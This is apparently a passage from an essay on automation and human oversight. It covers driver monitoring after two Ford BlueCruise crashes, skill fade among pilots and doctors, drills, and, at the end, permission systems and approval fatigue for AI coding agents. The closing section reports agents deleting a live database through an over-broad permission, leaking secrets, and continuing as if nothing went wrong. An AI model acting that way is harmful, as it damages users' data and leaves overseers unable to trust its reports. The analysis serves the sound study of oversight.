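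Ford said during the investigation that its balance between false braking and missed hazards was consistent with the rest of the industry. The NTSB partly supports this. It concludes that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' collision avoidance systems, and notes that official rating tests at the time used much lower speeds. It also praises Ford for limiting hands-free driving to mapped highways and for using a camera as well as a steering sensor.

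The NTSB does not recommend that Ford tell drivers about the 65 mph rule. Its finding that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash is hard to accept, because it could not find out how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise, and the San Antonio driver could not have learned the rule from the manual. Knowing the rule would have given him a reason to look up for longer, though it might not have changed what he did.

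### How driver monitoring works

A *driver monitoring system* estimates whether a driver is paying attention to the road and gives a warning if not. The oldest common method measures the small forces that a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. This is a poor measure of attention because people can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere, and some cheat by attaching a weight to the wheel. Before a fatal crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla driver had Autopilot engaged for 37 minutes, during which the sensor detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

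Cameras give more direct evidence of the driver's attention. The software estimates where the driver's eyes and head are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windshield, the instruments or the central screen. Ford counts only gaze at the windshield as attentive.

The designer must also decide how to count glances. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, expects a warning when the driver looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the ten-second count. In San Antonio, the three-second limit would have brought the last warning forward by two to five seconds, and glances of 0.4 seconds would not have reset the ten-second count. But the driver might have responded to an earlier warning with only another quick glance.

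If a driver doesn't respond, the warnings usually escalate. In the Mach-E, they began with a message on the instrument display, and a chime unless the driver was looking at the instruments. A continuous sound and a vibration followed. If the driver still didn't look up, the car braked to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it couldn't detect the lane markings. This was a kind of safe default state, but a driver could postpone the slowdown indefinitely by glancing at the road every few seconds.

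Some systems also have a lockout, which stops drivers who keep ignoring warnings from using the automation. This gives drivers a reason to comply, but a monitor can produce false alarms. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance systems. Some reported that Autopilot had switched itself off while they were supervising it. The interviewees came mostly from Tesla forums and other online communities, and 91% were men, so the interviews can't show how common this is. A lockout would be safest if it took effect only after the driver had taken over, because switching off the steering while the driver is looking away creates the danger the monitor is meant to prevent.

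### What trials and field data show

Studies of everyday driving reviewed by the NTSB find that people handle phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer, when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually. In a four-week trial by Reagan and colleagues, drivers did this considerably more with a newer system than with an older one from the same manufacturer. The newer system could steer for longer without interruption. Some of the difference from manual driving may arise because people use automation where driving is easy, which is also where they relax.

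Longer glances away from the road increase the risk of a crash. In a simulator study of manual driving, Horrey and Wickens made a hazard appear just as drivers looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and sometimes crashed. The San Antonio driver's glances at the screen in his last five seconds lasted 1 to 1.6 seconds, so each alone would have been only moderately risky. His very brief looks at the road in between were the greater problem, because people often miss rare hazards in a brief view, even when they are looking for them.

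It is less clear whether Level 2 systems change how often people crash. In 2024, Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash avoidance features such as emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates. But the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and the study counted crashes whether or not drivers were using the system. If owners used it for only a small share of their driving, even a large effect on safety would be hard to detect.

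US crash reports can't settle the matter either. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was active in the previous 30 seconds, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. Tesla's cars usually notify the company of crashes automatically, which probably explains much of the gap.

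None of these studies measures how many crashes driver monitoring itself prevents. To find out, researchers would need to compare cars that have the same automation but different monitors, and to know when drivers were using the automation.

### European and American rules

Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have a system that warns distracted drivers, and it extended the requirement to all new cars from July 2026. The system must track the driver's gaze during manual driving as well as partial automation. New cars must also record what their safety systems were doing in the 30 seconds before a crash. Euro NCAP's stricter criteria are voluntary, but a car needs a camera-based monitor to earn a top rating.

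When the NTSB finished its investigation in March 2026, the United States had no standard for driver monitoring and did not require cars to record data about partial automation. IIHS rates monitoring systems partly on how easily drivers can trick them, but it has no legal power. Congress had ordered the government to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring new cars to have technology to prevent impaired driving, but the government missed the deadline.

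The United States has a strict new standard for automatic emergency braking, which most new cars must meet by September 2029. They will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least start braking at up to about 90 mph, including at night. In the NTSB's example, a car traveling at 62 mph must begin braking 146 feet before an obstacle to stop just in time. If it were traveling at 74 mph and began braking at the same point, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. Braking would still reduce the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

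This could save more lives in crashes like these than better monitoring could, because it works even if the driver is drunk or looking at a phone. But the standard covers only certain hazards, so drivers will still have to deal with the rest.

### What a monitor cannot do

A camera can detect where someone is looking, but not what they understand. Victor and colleagues (2018) found that drivers with their hands on the wheel can see a hazard and still fail to act because they expect the car to respond. The pilots in the previous section who looked at a false mode without questioning it had a similar problem. Still, someone who isn't looking at the road is unlikely to understand what is happening on it, so a monitor that reliably detects when drivers look away removes one common cause of failure.

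People also adapt to being monitored. Mueller and colleagues studied a system that required hands on the wheel and found that drivers received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Drivers may come to treat such frequent warnings as routine reminders to touch the wheel. Designers can respond with stricter rules, such as the two-second reset, but these will also produce more false alarms for attentive drivers.

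Another response is for the driver and the car to share control of the steering. Research by Fuchs and colleagues suggests that this makes drivers more engaged, although the car keeps to the centre of the lane less precisely. It requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so it gives up the main selling point of hands-free driving.

Finally, a monitor may encourage reliance, because a driver who gets no alerts may conclude that they are paying enough attention. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and the monitor had also classed him as attentive. This is only one case, and he had an obvious interest in saying so. In an IIHS survey, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Something about the systems or their marketing seems to affect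 reliance, but the survey doesn't show whether monitoring contributes.

Even if monitors encourage some reliance, removing them would probably be worse, since people also stop watching when nothing checks their gaze, as at Williston. It would be better to keep monitoring drivers when the automation is off, as Europe requires, because a monitor that works only while the automation is on can't help a driver who wrongly believes it is on. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, bent down to pick up a phone because he mistakenly thought his Tesla was driving itself, and the car veered into oncoming traffic.

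### Designing alerts for a rare duty

An alert has to come early enough for the person to notice, understand and act. For a car travelling at speed *v*, with a driver who takes time *t* to respond and brakes that slow it at rate *a*, the distance needed to stop is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

If the car can reliably recognise a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead, the driver takes three seconds to respond and *a* is 7 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is about 49 mph. If the driver takes five seconds, it falls to about 36 mph. To travel safely at 80 mph with a three-second response, the car would have to recognise the vehicle from about 200 metres. Designers should therefore set the top speed of a hands-free mode according to how far ahead the car can warn the driver, in line with NTSB recommendations.

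The alert should also be specific. Drivers may think a glance is enough when they see "Watch the road", while "Stopped vehicle ahead" gives them a reason to keep looking. If the car can't detect the hazard, it can at least display its limits, such as that it won't slow for stopped vehicles when traveling above 65 mph. Drivers may stop noticing a message they see on every trip, so the message is not a substitute for a lower speed.

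Escalation can reduce the harm from false alarms. A quiet prompt can appear on weak evidence, because a needless glance does little harm, while a loud alarm or hard braking should wait for stronger evidence. The escalation should end only when the driver does something that shows real engagement, such as watching the road for two seconds or braking.

If the driver does not respond, the car should move to a safe default state by itself. Stopping in a traffic lane is a poor choice on a highway, because it creates another stationary vehicle like the ones these two Fords hit. The car should pull over if it can. If it can't, it can still slow down as soon as the driver's glances away begin to add up. In a Mach-E, dropping below 65 mph would also allow the cruise control to brake for stationary vehicles again, provided the sensors recognised them.

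## Practising the duties that people rarely perform

Even a timely alert achieves little if the person no longer knows how to perform the duty. Bainbridge expected operators to lose both their feel for controlling a process and the knowledge needed to diagnose it. Later research suggests that the two fade at different rates, which affects what people should practise and how often.

### Which skills fade

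In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, working out where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

Automation does much of the flying for airline pilots. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally. Even so, the pilots flew fairly well by hand. They did worst during go-arounds, straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one hand-flown condition.

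The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route. Only one completed the arrival, approach and go-around without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Nearly all of them could still operate the older radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

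The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who diagnosed it | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow altimeter | 16 of 16 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Wrong heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

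The third fault resembles the one on Air France flight 447. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation and no record of how well these 16 had once performed, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but not how much they had declined. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and Casner and colleagues suggest that following along with the automation may help maintain navigation skill. However, the sample was small, and a general tendency to lose concentration could explain the correlation just as well.

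More recent evidence on hand-flying is less reassuring. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a talk by Sunjoo Advani, a training consultant, who reported that at one airline 25 to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. A senior instructor also struggled to fly straight and level in direct law, which removes most of the computer's help. Advani had surveyed training managers and chief pilots at about 23 airlines, and 30% admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand.

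That is about seven airlines, and the survey asked managers for their opinions without testing any pilots, so "crisis" is too strong a word. The managers' ignorance is still a problem, because an airline that doesn't measure a skill can't tell whether its pilots are losing it.

### Do doctors get worse after working with AI?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works.

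*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced an AI system in late 2021. Once introduced, the system was used on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate was 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% on the days without AI in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

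The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the doctors' workload had also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. With more patients to examine, doctors may have spent less time withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report withdrawal times.

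The results *with* AI are also hard to explain by loss of skill alone. On days when they used AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, even though earlier trials had found that AI raises detection. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

If the decline was real, forgetting is an unlikely cause. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and were still doing 47% of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and focused when it is off. Regular unaided work might not fix that, since the doctors were already doing plenty of it.

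A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found that unaided detection held steady. It followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at unaided detection beforehand improved.

This study has its own weaknesses. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the research team included developers of the AI system. There were also 31 invasive cancers among the patients whom doctors examined without AI, compared with 16 among those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team attributes this mostly to unmeasured differences between the patients, which would also make the detection rates harder to compare. The team concludes that studies of deskilling differ too much in their methods to settle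 the question.

Neither study tested doctors who had gone years without unaided work. The closest evidence is research from 2018, described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), on accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Practice can also refresh only skills that someone once learned. Lenharo reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% and the others 67%. Someone who has supervised automation since the start of their career may need training in the manual task before a refresher would help.

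### Handing the task back for a while

The simplest form of practice is to return an automated task to its operator for a short time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in the kind of flight simulation described earlier, in which an automatic routine handled engine faults while people did other tasks. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions. One group got the engine task back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Another got it back only if they had been monitoring badly, and control groups never got it back.

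Participants in all groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that were given the task back for ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterwards.

The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts for a full shift or longer. Its participants had only recently learned the task, so the improvement probably came more from better attention than from recovered skill. Even so, the remedy takes only ten minutes of ordinary work, and few other attempts to improve monitoring have done as well.

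Later systems try to choose when to give the operator more work by measuring the operator. This is a form of *adaptive automation*, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during operation. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) recorded the brain waves of 14 professional air traffic controllers through electrodes on the scalp. Every five minutes, software estimated whether a controller's vigilance had been low. If it had, the software reduced the automation and gave the controller more to do.

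Each controller worked one 45-minute scenario with this system and one with the automation fixed at its highest level. The software classed the controllers as having low vigilance 39% of the time with the system and 60% of the time without it.

The experiment used the same brain-wave index to trigger the changes and to measure this result. Besides returning manual work, the reduced automation highlighted aircraft that the controller had not looked at and prompted the controller with questions about the traffic. The experiment also did not include a scenario that returned work at fixed times. Parasuraman and colleagues got an improvement with a schedule alone, so a schedule might work nearly as well as brain-wave monitoring.

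Reviews of adaptive automation in general are mildly favourable. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found limited evidence that adaptive automation helps operators recognise and recover from automation failures. However, a system that reduces busy people's workload won't necessarily give them the practice they need to stay skilled.

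Handing a task back to the operator for practice is safest when little is happening. If the operator has stopped paying attention, a sudden handover in a difficult situation creates the kind of takeover that the practice is meant to prepare them for.

### Artificial targets

Another approach, used in airport security, is *threat image projection*, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The system then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial, whether they reported it or missed it. Screeners therefore see threats much more often than real ones occur, and they find out about their misses, which almost never happens with real threats.

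We can use the earlier signal detection model to estimate the effect of artificial faults. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are real faults, and an ideal observer with a sensitivity of 2 treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. Adding 1,000 artificial faults raises the share of faults from 1% to 10%.

| | Without artificial faults | With 1,000 artificial faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cases with a fault | 1% | 10% |
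| Threshold | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Real faults caught, out of 100 | 10 | 46 |
| False alarms | 5 | 178 |

The artificial faults lower only the observer's threshold for reporting a fault, so the observer catches more than four times as many real faults but also raises far more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting when looking for bombs, but not when looking for minor faults. The calculation doesn't include the possibility that feedback may also teach people what faults look like, which would raise their sensitivity and reduce both missed faults and false alarms.

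Laboratory research supports the general idea. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a suitable threshold when they went back to rare targets. An employer could therefore concentrate the artificial cases in brief sessions and leave the rest of the work undisturbed.

Artificial targets also let an employer measure how often people miss faults, because it knows exactly how many it inserted. This is hard to measure any other way, since an employer can't count the real faults that nobody noticed.

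The figure can be misleading if screeners learn to recognise the inserted pictures, or if the pictures show only familiar items. Players of the baggage-screening game described earlier missed most of the rarest items, so screeners' success at spotting common pistols would be a poor guide to whether they would spot an unusual bomb. The collection needs many kinds of target, and the pictures need to be replaced often.

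The method suits tasks in which a person inspects separate cases and a false report does little harm. It is riskier in live control, where an artificial engine fault could lead a pilot to shut down a healthy engine or could hide a real fault that occurs at the same time. Designers who use it there should ensure that the operator's response to an artificial alarm affects only the display, and that any real alarm immediately removes the artificial one.

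### Training for surprise

A simulator lets people practise failures that would be too dangerous to create in operation. But if the crew know which failure is coming, they don't practise noticing or understanding it, the stages that took longest in the accidents described earlier.

Landman and colleagues tested a remedy in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised handling control problems in a simulated aircraft of a largely unfamiliar type. Ten practised the problems in a predictable, unvarying form, and the other ten practised the same problems with more variety and less warning. All 20 then faced a surprise scenario that required what they had learned.

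The pilots whose practice was unpredictable took longer to identify the failures during training, but they understood and handled the surprise scenario better. The two groups did about equally well in control tests that did not depend on this knowledge, so being used to surprises probably does not fully explain the difference. An instructor who judged the training by how smoothly the practice sessions went would have chosen the less effective method.

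The groups were small, and the pilots were tested soon after practising, in the same simulator. The result is a good reason to vary training, but it doesn't show that pilots would perform better in a real emergency a year later.

In *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2025) surveyed 92 commercial, military and private pilots, 95% of whom had been startled or surprised in flight. Pilots who rated their training as more varied and unpredictable did not report significantly less stress during these events. This is only weak evidence against such training, because the pilots were relying on memory and a pilot can feel great stress and still perform well.

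Ko and colleagues also asked pilots about techniques for managing the first moments of shock. The pilots rated breathing exercises as more effective than other methods, though only 23% had received training in them. They saw lack of time as the main obstacle to using one such method in critical events. A breathing exercise may help in an emergency that lasts for minutes, such as Air France 447, but not when a driver has two seconds to brake.

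Practice in one scenario may not transfer to another. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study said that their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they dealt with the three faults no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. A comparison of seven pilots with nine could easily miss a real benefit, but the result is consistent with the case of flight 447, whose crew had all practised for unreliable airspeed.

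Varied training is the natural response, though no simulator programme can cover every fault. Instructors can vary the cause, the timing and the misleading cues while keeping the task the same. When airspeed readings are unreliable, the pilot's task is to recognise that they disagree and then fly by pitch and power.

### Scheduled manual operation

Airlines can also have pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. The FAA recommends that airlines allow more opportunities for this and avoid overly prescriptive automation policies. EASA, its European counterpart, advises airlines to do a risk assessment first.

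In Advani's survey, most managers favoured practising manual flying on passenger flights, and only 17% of the airlines limited manual training to simulators. But Halldale reports that many airlines discourage or forbid practice on passenger flights. Pilots also fear that a small deviation will show up in flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flights, and make them look bad. Less experienced pilots practise least, although they have the most to gain.

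Advani argues that simulators are too forgiving and can't reproduce real weather, traffic and fatigue. Flying by hand in good conditions is also limited as practice, because it is nothing like an emergency. The two seem to complement each other, since flying by hand builds confidence with the real aircraft and simulator sessions include failures.

The skills a pilot practises depend on which part of the automation is switched off. In Casner's sample, 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes flew without the autopilot, but with the flight director still showing them how to steer. This gave them practice in controlling the aircraft by hand but left the decisions to the computer. None of the 16 practised navigating without the computer, the task in which they made serious errors. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice in navigation and diagnosis, and think that computer-based simulators might be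 good enough for it.

On some automated metro lines, drivers take over the driving at set times to stay in practice. The system that enforces speed limits and keeps trains apart can stay on while the driver handles the acceleration and braking, so it catches the worst mistakes, as in the reversed roles described earlier. Airlines can only partly copy this, by having one pilot fly manually in quiet airspace and good weather while the other monitors.

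Doctors may adopt the idea too. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) reports that Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, have proposed that trainees regularly work through cases without AI, much as pilots fly without the autopilot. They worry most about trainees who never learn to reason through a diagnosis, because a doctor who has forgotten how may be able to relearn.

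Scheduled manual work is popular with experts, but there is little evidence that it works. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between pilots' recent practice and how well they flew by hand on arrival or approach. No study described here compares airlines or hospitals that schedule such work with others that don't. Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution" to deskilling yet.

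### Planned outages

Another way to practise is to switch the automation off on purpose and see what stops working. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how the company did this with Chubby, a service that helps its other programs coordinate their work. The global version of Chubby failed so rarely that engineers began to write programs that could not run without it. When it did fail, these programs failed too, often in ways users could see.

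Google's engineers decided that Chubby should meet its availability target but not greatly exceed it. If Chubby had not failed enough in a given quarter to use up its permitted downtime, they took it down deliberately. The outage exposed any recently written program that depended on Chubby.

The availability target limits how long a planned outage can last. If the target were 99.99%, for example, the service could be down for about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. A planned outage of that length would still give users the availability Google promised, and they have no grounds to rely on more.

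Chubby's outages tested software, but the same method can show which tasks people can no longer do. If a firm had turned off its accounting system for one day each quarter, it would have found out years earlier that its staff had forgotten how to do the work themselves.

Google could take Chubby offline on purpose because a few minutes without it did limited harm and engineers could restore it at will. Nobody should disable a stall protection system on a passenger flight to test the crew. Where failure would be dangerous, the outage should be run in a simulator, or at one site with a second team ready to step in. It should also have a fixed end time and a quick way to stop it early.

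### How often to practise

Engineers face a similar question with standby safety devices, such as an emergency generator. A generator can break while idle, and nobody will know until the next test or power cut. Its *unavailability* is the share of time when it would not work if someone needed it.

Let λ be the number of hidden failures per year and *T* the number of years between tests, and suppose that each test finds and repairs any failure. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the device has already failed is about λ*t*. This rises steadily from 0 to λ*T* just before the next test, so its average is

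average unavailability ≈ λ*T*/2

If an operator loses a rarely used skill once every two years on average, λ is 0.5. Yearly tests then give 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25, so the operator would be unready a quarter of the time. Quarterly tests give about 0.06. (The formula is an approximation for small values of λ*T*. The exact figure for yearly tests is 0.21.)

The result can help balance the cost of drills against the cost of being unready. At the waterworks described earlier, a chemical spill happens every ten years and the operator must close the river intake. Suppose a drill costs $500 and failing to close the intake costs $400,000. The expected yearly loss is then 0.1 × $400,000 × the unavailability.

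| Time between drills | Unavailability | Drills per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.25 | $500 | $10,000 | $10,500 |
| 3 months | 0.06 | $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| 1 month | 0.02 | $6,000 | $800 | $6,800 |

If *c* is the cost of a drill, *r* the number of real events per year and *D* the loss when the operator is unready, the total is lowest when

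*T* = √(2*c* / λ*rD*)

For the waterworks, the best interval is 0.22 years, or a little under three months. This interval grows only with the square root of the time between spills, so if spills were four times rarer, the waterworks should still drill about every five months. Managers who cut drills in proportion to emergencies will therefore practise too little.

Human skill fits this formula only loosely. A skill fades gradually, unlike a generator, which either starts or doesn't. Mengelkoch's pilots also forgot procedures long before their handling of the controls declined, so no single λ describes a person. One drill may restore only part of what an operator has forgotten, whereas a technician can repair a generator fully after a failed test. But practice strengthens a skill, while running a generator wears it out slightly, so λ should fall as the drills go on.

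The formula also assumes that the test resembles the real demand. A generator responds the same way to a simulated power cut as to a real one. But an operator who has just read the emergency plan to prepare for a scheduled drill may pass easily and be no better prepared for a real spill months later.

The calculation is still useful for finding intervals that are plainly too long. Mengelkoch's pilots had lost a good deal of skill after four months, and US rules bar pilots from flying by instruments alone if they have not practised in the past six months. By comparison, a yearly exercise looks too infrequent for a demanding duty with many steps.

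### The costs of drills

Drills can cause accidents, and seafarers have died in lifeboat drills. The cost of a drill should include this risk. If each drill at the waterworks had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $400,000 closure, the risk would add $400 to the $500 cost of each drill, and the best interval between drills would lengthen to about three and a half months. Where a drill is much more dangerous, people can practise the diagnosis and decisions in a simulator and carry out the hazardous step less often.

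Surprise drills measure readiness better than announced ones, but people who have had many of them may assume that a real emergency is another drill. One answer is to require the full response every time and reveal only afterwards that it was a drill, as in threat image projection. If completing the response would do harm, an observer can stop the operator at the last step. The organisation can also announce that a drill will happen within the next two months, so that staff can prepare for the risks without knowing the day.

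Drills also take time from other work, and some old skills may not be worth keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, the technology can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

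His example is a fair objection to preserving every manual skill. But it holds only if the new method covers the emergencies that the old skill covered, and "many" complications are not all of them. Before an organisation stops training a skill, it should ask what would happen if the automation failed and nobody had that skill. It can drop the skill if the system would stop safely, but anyone the plan still requires to take over needs the practice.

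### Measuring whether practice works

Someone's performance on their first attempt at an unannounced test, in a variation they haven't practised, is a better measure of readiness than attendance or pass rates. Pass rates reveal little because people usually pass a test that they expect and have seen before. The first attempt matters most because people get only one in a real emergency, and a second attempt measures how quickly they relearn.

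The examiner should time each stage of the response and compare the total with the time available. At the waterworks, the operator has 30 minutes to close the intake. Someone who takes 25 minutes in a drill may pass, but has only five minutes to spare if a real response goes more slowly.

An organisation could test how often operators need to practise by randomly assigning them to practise every one, three or six months, then giving them all a surprise test just before their next session. If the six-month group does as well as the others, practising every six months is enough. If it does badly on diagnosis but well on the physical steps, only diagnosis needs more frequent practice.

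A few successful drills are weak evidence that failures are rare. If 20 surprise drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 successes in a row, or nearly 15 years of quarterly drills for one operator. Organisations with similar duties should therefore pool their results, including the failures. Staff will report failures honestly only if a poor drill leads to more training instead of a mark on their record. Advani's pilots would need the same assurance before they felt free to fly by hand.

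## AI agents that act with and without approval

A person who supervises an AI agent may approve dozens of actions a day but gets much less practice at rejecting them.

In an AI agent, a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and a surrounding program called the *harness* carries it out and returns the result. The harness's permission system lets some actions run without approval, asks the user to approve others and blocks the rest. The user is in the loop for actions that wait for approval. For actions that run without it, the user is on the loop if there is time to step in, and otherwise out of the loop.

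Users can change these permissions as they work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, note that two coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, let a user approve an action once or grant a broader permission for the session or longer. Some products also have modes that change the rules for many actions at once. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes several:

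- **Manual** asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.
- **Accept edits** lets the agent change, move and delete files in the working folder without asking.
- **Plan** lets the agent investigate and propose changes, but normally stops it from editing until the user approves the plan.
- **Auto** has a second AI model review actions in place of the user.
- **Bypass permissions** lets nearly everything run.

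A user can also write rules that forbid particular actions, and these apply in every mode.

### One short session

In this invented session, a developer asks an agent to correct the tax on a shop's invoices.

| Step | What the agent tries to do | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read 12 files | It runs freely |
| 2 | Correct the tax calculation | The developer approves it once |
| 3 | Test the program with `run test` | The developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again for `run`" |
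| 4 | Open a file of passwords | A rule blocks it |
| 5 | Repeat the tests nine times | They run freely |
| 6 | Clear out old test data with `run reset` | It runs freely and empties the live customer database |
| 7 | Upload the corrected program | The developer approves it, and the upload overwrites a colleague's work |

At step 3 the developer was thinking about tests, but the permission covers every command that begins with `run`. By step 6, emptying the database has become an unsupervised function, because the agent can do it in under a second without asking anyone.

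Step 7 is a task that people rarely have to do. The system sent the approval request to the right person at the right time, but the developer had already approved 39 harmless requests that day, and this one looked much like the others.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows an approval request that Codex made when a user wanted to replace one word in one file. The request displayed a dense line of code and the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Since `sed -i` changes files directly, a user who chooses that option to fix one word may also be permitting later changes to other files.

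### Damage reports and interviews

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

The user's review of the agent's actions was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request gave too little information to judge (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script may not show what the script does.

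Weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 reports and the model's mistakes to 168, so users were not the most common cause. Where the aftermath was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, and 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions.

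| How respondents handle requests | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 77% |
| Read requests carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |
| Approve by default | 21% |

These figures are self-reported, so the true rates of skimming and default approval are probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. This is *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny when a system asks a person to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless.

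Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than what the user wants. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions, so they could turn a tired user's approvals into standing permissions.

Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to let an agent read files than change them. Limiting changes helps prevent damage, but an agent that can only read files can still leak secrets. Leaked secrets accounted for 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues studied, and restoring a backup cannot undo a leak. Many respondents recognised this risk, since 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

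### Are experienced users complacent?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.)

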